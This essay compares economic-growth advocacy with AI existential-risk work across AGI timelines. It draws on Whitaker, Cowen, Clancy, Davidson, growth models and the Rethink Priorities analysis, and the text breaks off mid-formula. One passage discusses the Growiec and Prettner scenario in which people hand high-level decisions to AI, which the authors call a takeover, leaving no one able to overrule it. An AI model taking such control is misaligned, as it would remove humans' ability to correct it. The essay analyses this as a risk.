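# Which AGI timelines favour economic growth work, and which favour existential-risk work

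## The question and the four scenarios

Some people who want to improve the long-run future try to speed up economic growth. Others try to prevent existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The two groups come from much the same circles, and each would be glad to see the other succeed. They disagree about marginal resources, meaning where the next dollar or working hour should go. Hardly anyone in either group wants society to spend its whole budget on one cause.

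Much of the answer depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI timeline is the length of time until such a system arrives, or a probability distribution over that length. On a short timeline, AGI might raise growth so much that the gains from better housing or science policy are negligible by comparison, or it might cause an existential catastrophe. Which happens depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. On a long timeline, a higher growth rate has many decades to compound, and the danger from AI is far off.

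### The two agendas

The growth-first agenda is the view that raising the long-run rate of economic growth is the best use of marginal resources. Its most philosophical defender is Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he argues in *Stubborn Attachments* for maximising sustained growth without violating a few absolute human rights. The agenda's organised following is progress studies, a movement of writers, technologists and policy people who regard the progress of the last few centuries as the greatest thing that ever happened to humanity and think it has slowed over the past fifty years or so.

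In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, told Clara Collier, editor of Asterisk magazine, that the progress studies movement's policy aims include faster permitting, more housing, more immigration of talented people and new ways to fund research. Much of this is now called abundance, which is also a cross-party movement in American politics. Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026) lists progress studies as one of that movement's sources. Growth work in this sense is general. Speeding up AI is a separate proposal, and a person can favour either without the other.

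Existential-risk work aims to lower the probability of existential catastrophe, and in this dispute it mostly means AI safety. Many of its supporters are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Many also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. But people can support existential-risk work without being longtermists. Collier told Crawford that she is not a longtermist and has no idea what the world will look like in a million years. She is concerned with technologies that could arrive in the next few decades.

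### Accelerate or steer

In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), Crawford asks people who worry about existential risk ("XR") to help find the point their disagreement with progress advocates depends on. The piece opens by comparing humanity to passengers in a car on the highway of progress. Everyone agrees that the trip is good, and that faster would be better as long as the car does not crash. People who worry about existential risk think the car is out of control, so they want better steering before it accelerates, and perhaps less speed in the meantime. Progress advocates think the car is already losing speed, so they prioritize accelerating over steering.

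Max Daniel, a colleague of the philosopher Toby Ord at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had compared the movements shortly before, in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021). He found that both believe the Industrial Revolution did an enormous amount for human well-being and that people undervalue it. Longtermists would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb to any list of decisive events, because these first gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Progress advocates fear that growth will peter out, while longtermists fear more that it will continue and go wrong. Longtermists therefore favour "differential progress", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Daniel also noted that longtermists tend to expect AI to accelerate progress anyway. This seems more important than the image of the car, because people who expect that acceleration have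 little reason to work on speeding up progress themselves.

Few of the people who replied to Crawford wanted him to slow technological progress. Most thought such progress was good or roughly neutral, but a worse use of extra effort than reducing risk. One commenter argued that risk reduction is far more neglected. The world spends about 2% of its output on research and development and almost nothing on existential risk. Ord has suggested 0.1% of output as a reasonable target for risk reduction, and by the commenter's estimate even that would have been about a thousand times what was spent in 2021. The same commenter allowed that someone exceptionally gifted at progress studies might be 10 to 100 times more effective there, which could make it the better choice for that person.

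Another reply illustrated marginal reasoning with two investments, one returning 200 per dollar and the other 50. A small funder should put everything into the better one until that opportunity is used up. The commenter would therefore give millions entirely to existential risk, but not trillions. The case for risk work weakens as its funding grows, so a conclusion from 2021 does not necessarily hold in a year with far more safety funding.

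Crawford also worried about very small probabilities. One respondent had quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Crawford asked whether, by the same logic, a cut of 0.001 points would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. One commenter said yes, in the abstract, and another refused a trade of that kind. Several thought the example was irrelevant because the real numbers are much larger. One of them guessed, off the top of their head, that the AI-safety community could reduce the risk by about 3 percentage points, and much of this objection depends on that guess. Crawford ended up somewhere between supporting risk work and being neutral about it, and could not see it as the only thing worth any marginal resources.

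### Whitaker's scheme

Nick Whitaker took up Crawford's question later that year on his blog, High Modernism. He considered himself part of the progress community, though he notes in *Sequences* that he wrote on a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which pays for longtermist projects. Whitaker's *The Crux* (2021) starts from an extreme case. If the world ends next year, nobody should care about compounding returns, because there is no time for each year's growth to build on the last. Growth work needs a long run of fairly ordinary years, which AGI could cut short through catastrophe or through growth so fast that earlier gains become negligible.

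He therefore crosses two questions. Is AGI likely within 100 years? Is alignment likely?

| | Alignment likely | Alignment unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| AGI likely within 100 years | AGI soon brings exponential growth, so growth advocates can relax. | Existential-risk work wins the argument. All available people and money should go to averting unfriendly AGI. |
| AGI unlikely within 100 years | Growth advocacy makes sense, for the sake of children and grandchildren. Even so, marginal resources should not leave AI safety. | The same verdict: growth advocacy makes sense, but not at the expense of AI safety at the margin. |

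Whitaker's advice for a world with aligned AGI is only for growth advocates. Whether safety researchers could also relax depends on whether alignment would happen without them, which he does not discuss. If AGI is coming and alignment is unlikely, he says, effective altruists "have simply won the argument". He thought that progress advocates, himself included, had spent too little time deciding whether they lived in that world. This seemed to him the most fundamental practical disagreement between the movements, and it had received almost no debate.

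If AGI is far off, Whitaker's conclusion is the same whatever the situation with alignment. These two scenarios suit the progress movement best, but he would still not move marginal money out of AI safety. He argues that if humanity might flourish for millions of years, even a modest chance of protecting that future outweighs some extra growth over the next few centuries. He also thought, based on the estimates of the time, that the world was probably in neither scenario.

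His own sympathies were less one-sided than the table. He suggested that the best reply for progress advocates is that the big risks are all unknown in advance, so today's safety work will miss them, and a rich society with quick institutions is better protection. He was drawn to the view that longtermism is philosophically true but a poor guide to action, though he did not think his side was winning the debate.

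### What "likely" and "100 years" mean

Whitaker defines "likely" unusually in this scheme, as the lowest probability at which a person does not feel that the reasoning is Pascalian. Pascal's wager is the argument that one should believe in God even if God's existence is very improbable, because belief is a small sacrifice and hell is so terrible. A Pascalian bet is one where enormous stakes make up for a negligible chance. There is no agreed threshold for a negligible chance. According to Whitaker, Cowen treats bets on futures with a probability below 2% as Pascalian. Whitaker regards 2% as an upper bound for the threshold, and notes that it is about an applicant's chance of getting into Y Combinator, a start-up programme.

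A 20% chance of AGI can therefore count as likely. This mattered in 2021, when estimates varied widely. Whitaker cites two surveys in which AI experts put the chance of such AI by 2100 at 70% to 80%, and a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of both causes, which gives a range of 5% to 35% and a central estimate of about 20%. With the threshold at 2%, even Davidson's lowest figure puts the world in the top row. Opinion has since moved towards earlier dates. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, remarked at a Berkeley conference in October 2026 that long timelines "aren't what they used to be".

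Whitaker's definition of "likely" is sensible for deciding whether to worry about AGI, but much less so for deciding whether to stop caring about growth, because an event can meet the definition and still probably not happen. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving this century, there is an 80% chance that it won't, and that is the case in which growth work is valuable.

The test causes a worse problem for alignment. Read literally, it counts alignment as likely even at 10%, which would put the world in the cell where growth advocates can relax, despite a 90% chance of disaster. Whitaker surely did not mean this. The column makes sense only if alignment counts as unlikely whenever its chance of failing is too large to dismiss. Very few people could then place themselves in that reassuring cell, because they would have to be nearly certain of success. The bottom row also has a problem. If AGI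 within a century is so improbable that acting on it feels Pascalian, then funding AI safety looks like a Pascalian bet too, unless the money is meant for AGI in a later century.

The 100-year cut-off is also a stand-in. Whitaker says he means any period long enough for compounding returns to start to matter. In Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Cowen gives the example of a country that adds two percentage points to its annual growth rate. After 55.5 years its income is three times what it would otherwise have been, but after ten years it is only about 22% higher. Two points is a large boost, though Cowen calls it realistic for many emerging economies. With a boost of half a point, the tripling takes about 220 years. What counts as a short timeline therefore depends on how large a boost growth work can deliver. A single cut-off at 100 years also groups AGI in five years with AGI in 95, even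 though the later date would give growth work most of the century its advocates want.

### What the verdicts assume

Whitaker sets aside geopolitics and the question of who builds AGI first, and he doesn't define AGI or alignment. Other assumptions affect the choice between growth and safety more directly.

The question is how much good a higher growth rate does before AGI arrives, and whether any of that good lasts. The advice to relax makes sense only if the total benefit is close to zero.

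Aligned AGI may not bring explosive growth. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen sided with an expert who thinks AI may well raise growth rates but does not predict very rapid growth. If they are right, permitting and housing reform keep some of their value in a world with aligned AGI.

Whitaker's refusal to move money away from AI safety relies on the assumption that humanity would last millions of years if it survived AGI. That position looks weaker if civilisation would last only a few more centuries anyway.

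The table leaves out any effect that growth work and existential-risk work might have on each other. Growth could change the danger from AI, because a richer economy might build AGI sooner and might also pay for more safety research.

Whitaker would devote all effort to alignment in the worst scenario, which assumes that extra safety work makes alignment more likely. One commenter on *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* described the view that catastrophe is more than 90% likely and hardly anyone can change that, but that safety work still comes first, only because nothing else would have time to matter.

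Crawford told Collier that progress advocates tend to refuse to assign probabilities when there are too many unknown unknowns. Someone who refuses cannot say which cell the world is in. Collier replied that refusing amounts to saying we have no way to tell a coming singularity from a few more centuries of business as usual, and she did not believe that. If she is right and every cell gets some probability, a funder still has to decide how to divide the money among them.

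## What faster growth is worth over a century

How much a short timeline costs growth work depends on what faster growth would have achieved over a full century without AGI.

### Cowen's argument

Almost every policy leaves some people better off and others worse off, and economists and philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can add up the gains and losses. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, his summary of *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen starts with the one case he finds easy. He argues that life in a much richer society is better for nearly everyone, so the choices that lead to that society are good ones. His examples are that Denmark is a better place to live than Burkina Faso, and better today than it was in 1930. The argument applies only to large gaps in wealth. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen gives Wiblin,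 of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the example of a society three to five times richer than another. The argument doesn't settle whether a reform is good if it makes a country 5% richer but hurts some of its people.

Small differences in growth compound into large gaps. Cowen writes that if American growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, the country would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. He likens a well-run economy to the Crusonia plant, the economist Frank Knight's imaginary crop that keeps growing forever. Economies can grow in a similar way because people keep building on good ideas and seldom lose them.

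The long-run benefits of faster growth would matter much less if the distant future counted for little. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit a century away counts for less than 1% of the same benefit today. Cowen accepts such rates for a firm valuing its cash flows, but not for human well-being. On Conversations with Tyler, he said they can make a nickel today worth more than saving the whole world hundreds of years from now. He also imagined astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and return in the far future, having hardly aged. It would be absurd to care less about their safety because their ship was faster. This is a good argument against discounting people for their date of birth, but two other reasons for discounting still apply. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. There may also be no future people to benefit, or their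 world may be so different that today's reforms make no difference to it.

Cowen's definition of wealth includes leisure and environmental sustainability as well as GDP. He thinks wealth brings most other goods, such as health, creativity, tolerance and discovery. He values these for their own sake, and concedes that a utilitarian has only "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth past a certain level of comfort. Joshua Kim of Dartmouth takes up this point in a reply to the essay. He estimates that even with growth below 2%, American income per head will rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050, and he asks why the country should sacrifice community colleges or a higher minimum wage to make its grandchildren richer still. Logarithmic utility partly supports Kim, since an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. But growth multiplies incomes, and under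 logarithmic utility an extra 10% is worth the same at any income.

Cowen offers almost no theory of the human rights that limit his pursuit of growth, but he insists that growth must be sustainable, and a civilisation that ends does not grow. When Wiblin asked why anyone should raise the growth rate rather than stop it falling to zero, Cowen answered that his formula covers both. He said on Conversations with Tyler that earlier drafts of the book had much more on existential risk, which he cut because other books had covered the subject and growth seemed underrated at the margin. So his philosophy does not rank growth work above existential-risk work. That ranking depends on a judgement he had reached by 2018 about which work was more neglected, and a reader can reject that judgement while accepting every premise above.

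Cowen also told Wiblin that the most plausible rival to his view is that the time horizon is short, because the world will end soon or history will go into reverse. He replies that even if decline has, say, a 37% chance and progress 63%, the good futures still dominate the expected value. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks growth is pointless, but it does not help a donor choose between growth and safety, because safety work may be valuable in exactly the futures where growth work is not.

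### One extra percentage point

Suppose reformers raise an economy's growth rate from 2% to 3% and keep it there. After t years, income is (1.03/1.02)^t times what it would otherwise have been. That makes it 10% higher after 10 years and 165% higher after 100.

Income is not welfare, so the next step is to convert one into the other. Under logarithmic utility, a person's welfare in a given year is the natural logarithm of their consumption. Growth of 2% adds about 0.02 to that logarithm every year, and growth of 3% adds about 0.03. Call the difference d, which here is about 0.01. In year t:

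- welfare without the reform = starting welfare + 0.02 × t
- welfare with the reform = starting welfare + 0.03 × t
- gain in year t = d × t

Starting income cancels out, and so does the original growth rate. The gain is the same for a rich country as for a poor one, and it is ten times larger in year 100 than in year 10. The total up to year T is the sum of the yearly gains:

total gain = d × (1 + 2 + … + T) = d × T(T + 1)/2 ≈ d × T²/2

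On a graph, the yearly gains form a triangle whose length and height both grow in proportion to T, so the total gain over T years grows with T². The first ten years therefore contain roughly 1% of a century's gains. The table expresses welfare in years of doubled consumption per head, where one unit is the benefit to one person of consuming twice as much for a year.

| Years | Income at 2% (start = 100) | Income at 3% | Extra income | Total welfare gain per head | Share of the 100-year gain |
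|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 10% | 0.7 | 1% |
| 30 | 181 | 243 | 34% | 6.3 | 9% |
| 50 | 269 | 438 | 63% | 17.6 | 25% |
| 100 | 724 | 1,922 | 165% | 70.4 | 100% |

Three quarters of the benefit of faster growth over a century comes in the second 50 years. If AGI arrives in 30 years, which sounds like a long timeline to most people who follow AI, growth work achieves 9% of what it would over the full century.

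The rule that total gains grow with the square of the time horizon assumes logarithmic utility, under which doubling someone's income halves the value of their next dollar. That value may fall faster. If doubling income cuts it to a quarter instead, the yearly gain from faster growth peaks after about 40 years and then shrinks, because by then people would be rich with or without the reform. The first decade then supplies about 4% of the century's gain, and the whole century's gain, relative to the value of a dollar today, is only about a quarter of what it is under logarithmic utility. Faster-diminishing returns therefore reduce both the share of the gain that would be lost if AGI cut growth short and the value of faster growth itself.

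### Rates and levels

All of this assumes that the growth rate rises permanently. If the economy instead grows at 3% for one year and then returns to 2%, income is about 1% higher from then on. The yearly gain is a constant d, so the total up to year T is d × T. A permanent rise in the growth rate is therefore worth T/2 times as much, or 50 times as much over a century but only five times as much over a decade. A short timeline also reduces the value of a one-year rise by less, since the first ten years contain 10% of its century-long value, compared with 1% for a permanent rise.

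A steady risk of upheaval widens this difference. If each year has a chance r of changing the world so much that the gain disappears, a lasting rise in the growth rate has an expected value of roughly d/r², and the one-year boost has an expected value of roughly d/r. Doubling the risk therefore cuts the value of the lasting rise by three quarters and that of the one-year boost by half.

Advocacy for housing reform seems to produce a level effect rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate. If a city allows more building, people move there for better-paid work, and the gain is complete once they have moved. Gains like this can look like faster growth for decades. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) cites the economist Chad Jones, who attributes about half of American growth per head since the 1950s to changes that cannot continue indefinitely: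 workers got more schooling, a larger share of the population took jobs, and the economy wasted less of its labour and capital.

Research is the more promising route to a lasting rise in the rate, because ideas build on one another. The trouble is that they also get harder to find. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, uses a standard model in which the growth of productivity depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the level that productivity has already reached, A:

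growth of productivity = constant × L^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

The first exponent means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, partly because they duplicate one another's work. The second means that each time productivity doubles, the next 1% improvement takes about five times as much effort.

Suppose advocates permanently double the number of researchers in the world when productivity is growing by 1% a year. By this formula, growth jumps to about 1.7%, then sinks back towards 1% as the extra researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Productivity is about 6% higher than it would otherwise have been after 10 years, 13% after 30 and 22% after 100, and the gain never exceeds 24%. Higher productivity also leads to more investment in machines, which might bring the rise in income after a century to 35%. One extra percentage point of annual growth would raise income by as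 much in about 30 years. The formula's two exponents are uncertain because the historical data determine only a combination of them, but another pair that fits the same data gives a similar final productivity gain of 25%.

So even an enormous success for science advocates would eventually raise the level of output rather than its permanent growth rate. Growth would be faster only during the decades it took to reach that level. Cowen's examples of an extra one or two percentage points of growth a year for generations make sense for a poor country copying the technology of rich ones, as South Korea did, but they are a bad guide to what a Washington think tank can do for an economy that already has the latest technology. Cowen himself says economists know fairly well which policies damage growth but much less about which ones raise it significantly.

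### What a dollar of research buys

A level effect can still be an excellent bargain. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the United States stops all research and development (R&D) for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. The country saves a year's R&D budget, about 2.7% of GDP, and reaches every later level of productivity a year late. Each year from then on, its income is lower by one year's growth, or 1.8%. They divide the value of that loss by the saving:

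benefit per dollar = (g/r) / (x/y) = (0.018/0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

Here g is yearly growth, r is the discount rate and x/y is R&D as a share of GDP. A dollar of R&D therefore brings about $13 of benefits. The return is $9.50 with a discount rate of 7%, and almost $67 with a rate of 1%. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, which Jones and Summers regard as very conservative, the return is $4.90. If new ideas are useless without new machines, the cost of the machines must be included, and the return is $4.00 to $5.30. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, gives Jones and Summers' overall range as $4 to $20.

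These are average returns, but a donor wants to know the return on the next dollar. They are also measured in money. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) converts these returns into welfare and compares research with other ways to do good.

Davidson begins with a simplified case in which the world spends about $2 trillion a year on R&D and productivity grows by 1% a year. Spending an extra $20 billion, or 1% more, raises growth to 1.01% for one year and leaves 8 billion people 0.01% richer. Under logarithmic utility, 50 years of that gain is worth as much as a 10% raise for 400 million people for one year. Giving the $20 billion as $50 cash gifts to people who live on $500 a year happens to do the same amount of good.

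His fuller calculation gives 45% of this. He attributes only 40% of productivity growth to R&D, and assumes that a 10% advance in the richest economies eventually becomes 7% worldwide. Extra investment in machines multiplies the result by 1.5. His other corrections, which include the percentage gain fading over time, roughly cancel out. Jones and Summers shift the whole queue of projects by a year, so their gain is permanent. Davidson leaves later research effort unchanged, so later researchers find some of the missing ideas anyway. As a result, most of the benefit comes within the first hundred years, even though he discounts the future by only 0.2% a year.

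Open Philanthropy measured such results against the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On that scale, average R&D scores 45 and cash for people on $500 a year scores 100, both far below the organisation's 2022 threshold of 1,000 for its global health and well-being grants. Advocacy could still meet the threshold if each dollar brought about roughly $22 of extra research, which isn't absurd for a campaign that wins more visas for scientists. Davidson thought that science policy and skilled immigration would probably clear it. Even before counting any harm that new technology might do, he remained fairly sceptical that faster innovation should be the world's top priority.

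### Science that also brings danger

Clancy, also at Open Philanthropy, did count some of that harm. He compares the world as it is with one where science stops for a year. The pause delays the benefits of science, but also what he calls the time of perils, when small groups can engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones.

Clancy's estimate of the benefits of science starts with patents. About 24% of patents cite scientific papers directly, and because they are more valuable than average, he counts them as 30% of technological progress. He assumes that a year without science would halve progress in this group. Another 50% of progress depends on science indirectly and would slow by a fifth. Together, these losses equal a quarter of a year's technology-driven growth. He puts that growth at 1% a year, so a year of science permanently raises the level of income by 0.25%. He also credits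 science with 56% of the rise in life expectancy, so a year's pause would set health back by about seven months.

In Clancy's preferred version, the average dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000, if there are no new dangers. Income accounts for 39 of this, better health for 25, and the combination of the two for the rest. A simpler version gives 331, mainly because it lets small health gains enlarge the population indefinitely, which Clancy finds less believable. His figure for income is close to Davidson's 45, but this is partly coincidence, since they use very different discount rates and delays.

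Clancy bases his estimates of the dangers on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, debated with specialists. He infers from the superforecasters' answers that engineered pandemics would add 0.0021 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk of death. The biosecurity specialists' answers imply 0.0385 points. The return on science falls from 69 to 68 with the lower figure and to 48 with the higher. It would reach zero if the added risk were about 0.13 points a year, somewhat worse than repeating Covid-19's 2021 death toll every year.

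Extinction could reverse this result. The biosecurity specialists' forecasts imply a 0.023% chance each year that an engineered virus wipes out humanity. At that risk, faster science does net harm if the future that extinction would destroy is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present welfare. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk is over a hundred times lower, which raises that threshold to about 19,000 years. Only 14 specialists took part, so their estimate could easily be far off, but the superforecasters' estimate could be too.

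Clancy gives three-to-one odds that the superforecasters are right. He gives even odds that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, and even odds that faster science would get humanity through the danger sooner. Multiplying the chances that each of these is wrong, he puts the probability that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He admits that even a 6% chance could outweigh the benefits if the loss is large enough, and prefers to pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals. His calculation excludes any danger from AI because he thinks companies, not academic scientists, drive AI progress.

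His discount rate does include AI. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this. He took that number from a panel assembled by Open Philanthropy. The panelists' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

The annual chance that the old trends end matters a great deal because science takes a long time to raise incomes. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become technology in the leading economies and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person in the world. At 2% a year, there is a 22% chance that the old trends still hold after those 74 years. At 5% a year, that chance is about 2% and any gains last for a shorter time, so the income benefit of a year of science falls to roughly a twenty-fifth of his figure. For Americans, who wait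 only 20 years, it falls to about a fifth. Faster permitting and more housing can raise incomes within a few years, so their benefits would shrink much less.

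## Whether growth work still matters if AGI arrives and is aligned

Whitaker told growth advocates that they could relax if aligned AGI was on its way. His advice assumes that AGI will raise growth far more than any housing or science reform could, that it will do so soon, and that the boom will make the reform's gains negligible by comparison. The timing matters because a reform keeps producing benefits until the boom begins. The third assumption holds only for some kinds of gain, though people tend to treat it as obvious.

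### Why growth might explode

An economy cannot keep growing just by adding machines, because each extra machine is less useful when there are only so many people to work with it. Long-run growth needs new ideas, but the researchers who produce them are also scarce. AGI could end both shortages, because anyone with enough computers can run another copy of an AI worker. More output pays for more computers, which run more AI workers and researchers, and their work and ideas raise output again.

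Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put this into a formula. (The title uses a slang term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) Their threshold is higher than AGI: they mean AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They divide production into hardware, which does the physical work, and software, which decides what to do. Software comes from people and from computers:

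software = A × (h × N + ψ × χ × K)

Here A is the level of technology, N is the number of people and h is their average skill. K is the stock of machines, χK is the computing power within it, and ψ is the efficiency of the algorithms. The plus sign means computers can fully replace human thinking. The population grows slowly, but an economy can keep investing in computers, so the human term eventually becomes negligible and output is roughly proportional to K. Growth then approaches the growth rate of computing power, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20% to 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles every 32 months and is about 14 times as large after a decade.

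All of this changes if some tasks still need a person. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop and AI eliminates nine of them. Drug development becomes ten times faster, but after that it speeds up only if someone shortens the remaining year. In the same way, if part of production still requires human thinking, long-run growth again depends on making the people who do that part more productive.

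Growiec and Prettner include management, politics and military command among the essential tasks, so they think growth can explode only if people hand high-level decisions to AI. They call this a takeover even if people do it voluntarily, to cut costs or keep up with competitors. If people keep these decisions, growth speeds up but does not explode.

Whitaker's reassuring scenario therefore has two versions. Growth policy still matters in the version where people are in charge. If AI is in charge, advocates could stop worrying about growth, but everyone would depend on the AI staying aligned permanently, because nobody could overrule it. Growiec and Prettner may exaggerate how much human decisions would slow growth, since a company can expand quickly even if its board meets four times a year. But the more an economy relies on people to approve what AI does, the less it resembles the one in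 their formula.

### How fast growth might be

Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme worlds from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can do the work of any employee or researcher at least as well as a person, and can replicate itself. Sytsma ran his model many times with different plausible values for the unknown quantities. On average, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large.

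A minority of runs with very fast growth raise these averages considerably. The median gap was 2.6 points, which, if steady, makes an economy only about two thirds larger after 20 years. The gap reached 25 points or more when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and was smaller when they replaced only some of the researchers. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

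Sytsma assumes that AI is safe, that the transition costs nothing and that no policy gets in the way, so he regards his results as an upper bound. Even so, growth in Agent World averages only 4% to 6% a year. In 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Cowen a similar figure of about 5%. Growth at that rate would be extraordinary for a rich country, but the economy would still take about 14 years to double.

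Other economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth. Sytsma cites Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who think AI could greatly speed up innovation, but that growth might still hit a ceiling if some stages need people. William Nordhaus concluded that computing was not about to produce unlimited growth. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.10 to 0.16 points to growth over a decade. That is close to Sytsma's figure of 0.2 points for Tool World, so we can infer little from it about AI that can replace people altogether. Davidson has explored explosive scenarios that resemble Sytsma's fastest runs, as have Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI.

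Cowen expects institutions to absorb AI slowly. If he is right, the main limits on growth after AGI will be things like planning law, hospital rules and the habits of government departments. Growth advocates already work on some of these, so their work could then become more valuable. Growiec and Prettner doubt that such limits would last, because somebody will be tempted to take a large unused opportunity, and firms or countries that keep people in the loop may lose out to those that don't. But even a delay of ten or twenty years would give growth policy time to matter.

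### What happens to earlier gains

Suppose a reform makes a country 10% richer, and AGI then makes every country 14 times richer. If the reform's benefit grows in proportion, people in that country are still 10% richer than they would have been without the reform. This happens in Growiec and Prettner's automated economy, where output is proportional to the stock of machines, so a country that starts with 10% more machines and invests at the same rate stays 10% ahead. Under logarithmic utility, a 10% gain adds the same amount of welfare at any income, so the reform does as much good with the boom as without it.

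AGI could still make the gain redundant. If a science reform leads to discoveries that AI would soon have made anyway, the country loses its lead. A 10% lead is a head start of almost five years at 2% growth, but about four months at 30% growth.

The gain also shrinks if the value of an extra dollar falls faster with income than logarithmic utility assumes. If each doubling of income cuts that value to a quarter, an extra 10% of income is worth only a fourteenth as much to people who are 14 times richer.

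The benefits people get from growth before AGI arrives still count, whatever happens afterwards. If a city starts building more housing in 2028 and AGI arrives in 2038, its residents will have had up to ten years of lower rents and better jobs. Those benefits are a small part of what growth advocates hope for from a century of faster growth.

### Whether AGI makes other causes useless

Effective altruists have had much the same argument about global health, animal welfare and nuclear risk. In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team (2025) examined three reasons for giving up on such work: aligned AI might solve the problems anyway, misaligned AI might kill everyone and make solving them pointless, or AI might change the world so much that it is better to save resources and plan again afterwards.

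The team argues that aligned AI won't solve everything, because many problems need more than intelligence. Scientists developed very effective treatments for HIV, but political changes in the United States have since removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. The team cites an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. An aligned AI that obeys the law will also obey bad laws, so people will still have to campaign against them. If the hope that AI will solve everything were a reason to stop growth work, it would also be a reason to stop AI safety research, and few people draw that conclusion.

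If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, other work loses some of its expected value but keeps its value in the remaining 90% of cases. Pausing that work until the future of AI is clearer would also do damage, because a field that stops work loses its experts. The uncertainty cited as a reason to wait also makes it hard to know which AI projects will help.

The team doubts that the arrival of AGI will be a single event after which everything is different. In its example, research on health care infrastructure in a poor country is probably useless if AI transforms the situation next year, but might be extremely effective if that takes 20 years.

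Several commenters objected that the post answers the wrong question, because work on another cause can keep all its value and still do less good than work on AI. One suggested that AI might reduce the value of other causes by 50% to 90%, which could justify moving a lot of money without making those causes useless. The team agreed that AI can remove much of the value of many projects, but refused to apply one discount to all of them because AI makes some more valuable.

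The commenters are right that growth work can still be worth something without being the best use of a donor's next dollar. The analysis is more useful for comparing one reform with another.

### Which reforms gain and which lose

Rethink Priorities suggests listing the obstacles a project must overcome and asking whether AI can remove them. It is most confident that AI can invent things, expects AI to lower costs as well, and is much less sure that AI can change laws and attitudes. It also asks whether the project's opponents will benefit from AI and how soon the project will produce benefits. Rethink Priorities did not apply this test to growth policy, but the test distinguishes some growth reforms from others quite clearly.

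Work on getting permission to build power stations and transmission lines probably gains the most value if aligned AGI arrives. Growiec and Prettner list energy, the electricity grid and cooling among the things that could hold AI back, then assume that enough investment will overcome them, which it cannot do if nobody is allowed to build. In Sytsma's model, the best predictors of Agent World's lead are how efficiently the economy turns computing power into AI agents and how much it invests in computing. AI can draft an application for a new power line, but opponents can use it to draft objections, and an official still has to decide between them. Someone worried about AI cannot treat this as ordinary growth work, though, because connecting data centres faster also speeds up AI.

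Clinical trial reform also becomes more valuable if AI produces many more promising drugs, because each year of delay then holds back more of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects AI systems just short of AGI to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need extensive trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. Faster trials would still have to establish that a drug is safe in humans, which limits how much reform can achieve.

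General science funding and visas for scientists lose value on short timelines because they increase the supply of human researchers, and AGI would make research labour abundant. Their benefits also take decades to arrive, and AGI might make the same discoveries well before then. Some research is harder to replace, and Rethink Priorities gives experiments on people and manual data collection as examples.

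The case for housing reform is less clear. AI cannot grant planning permission, and more building starts to help within a few years. But much of the economic gain comes from people moving to cities where they earn more, and that gain shrinks if AI does most of the work. Cheaper and better housing would still be valuable, but the total benefit would be smaller than growth advocates usually describe.

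### Hastening AGI

A growth advocate who expects AGI to dwarf every other source of growth could instead try to make it arrive sooner. Whether that is a good idea depends on how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for the benefits.

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2023), starts with a simple case in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any point and keep what it has gained. Jones made up both numbers to illustrate the choice.

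He measures what people stand to lose by the value of a year of life. For an average American this is about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

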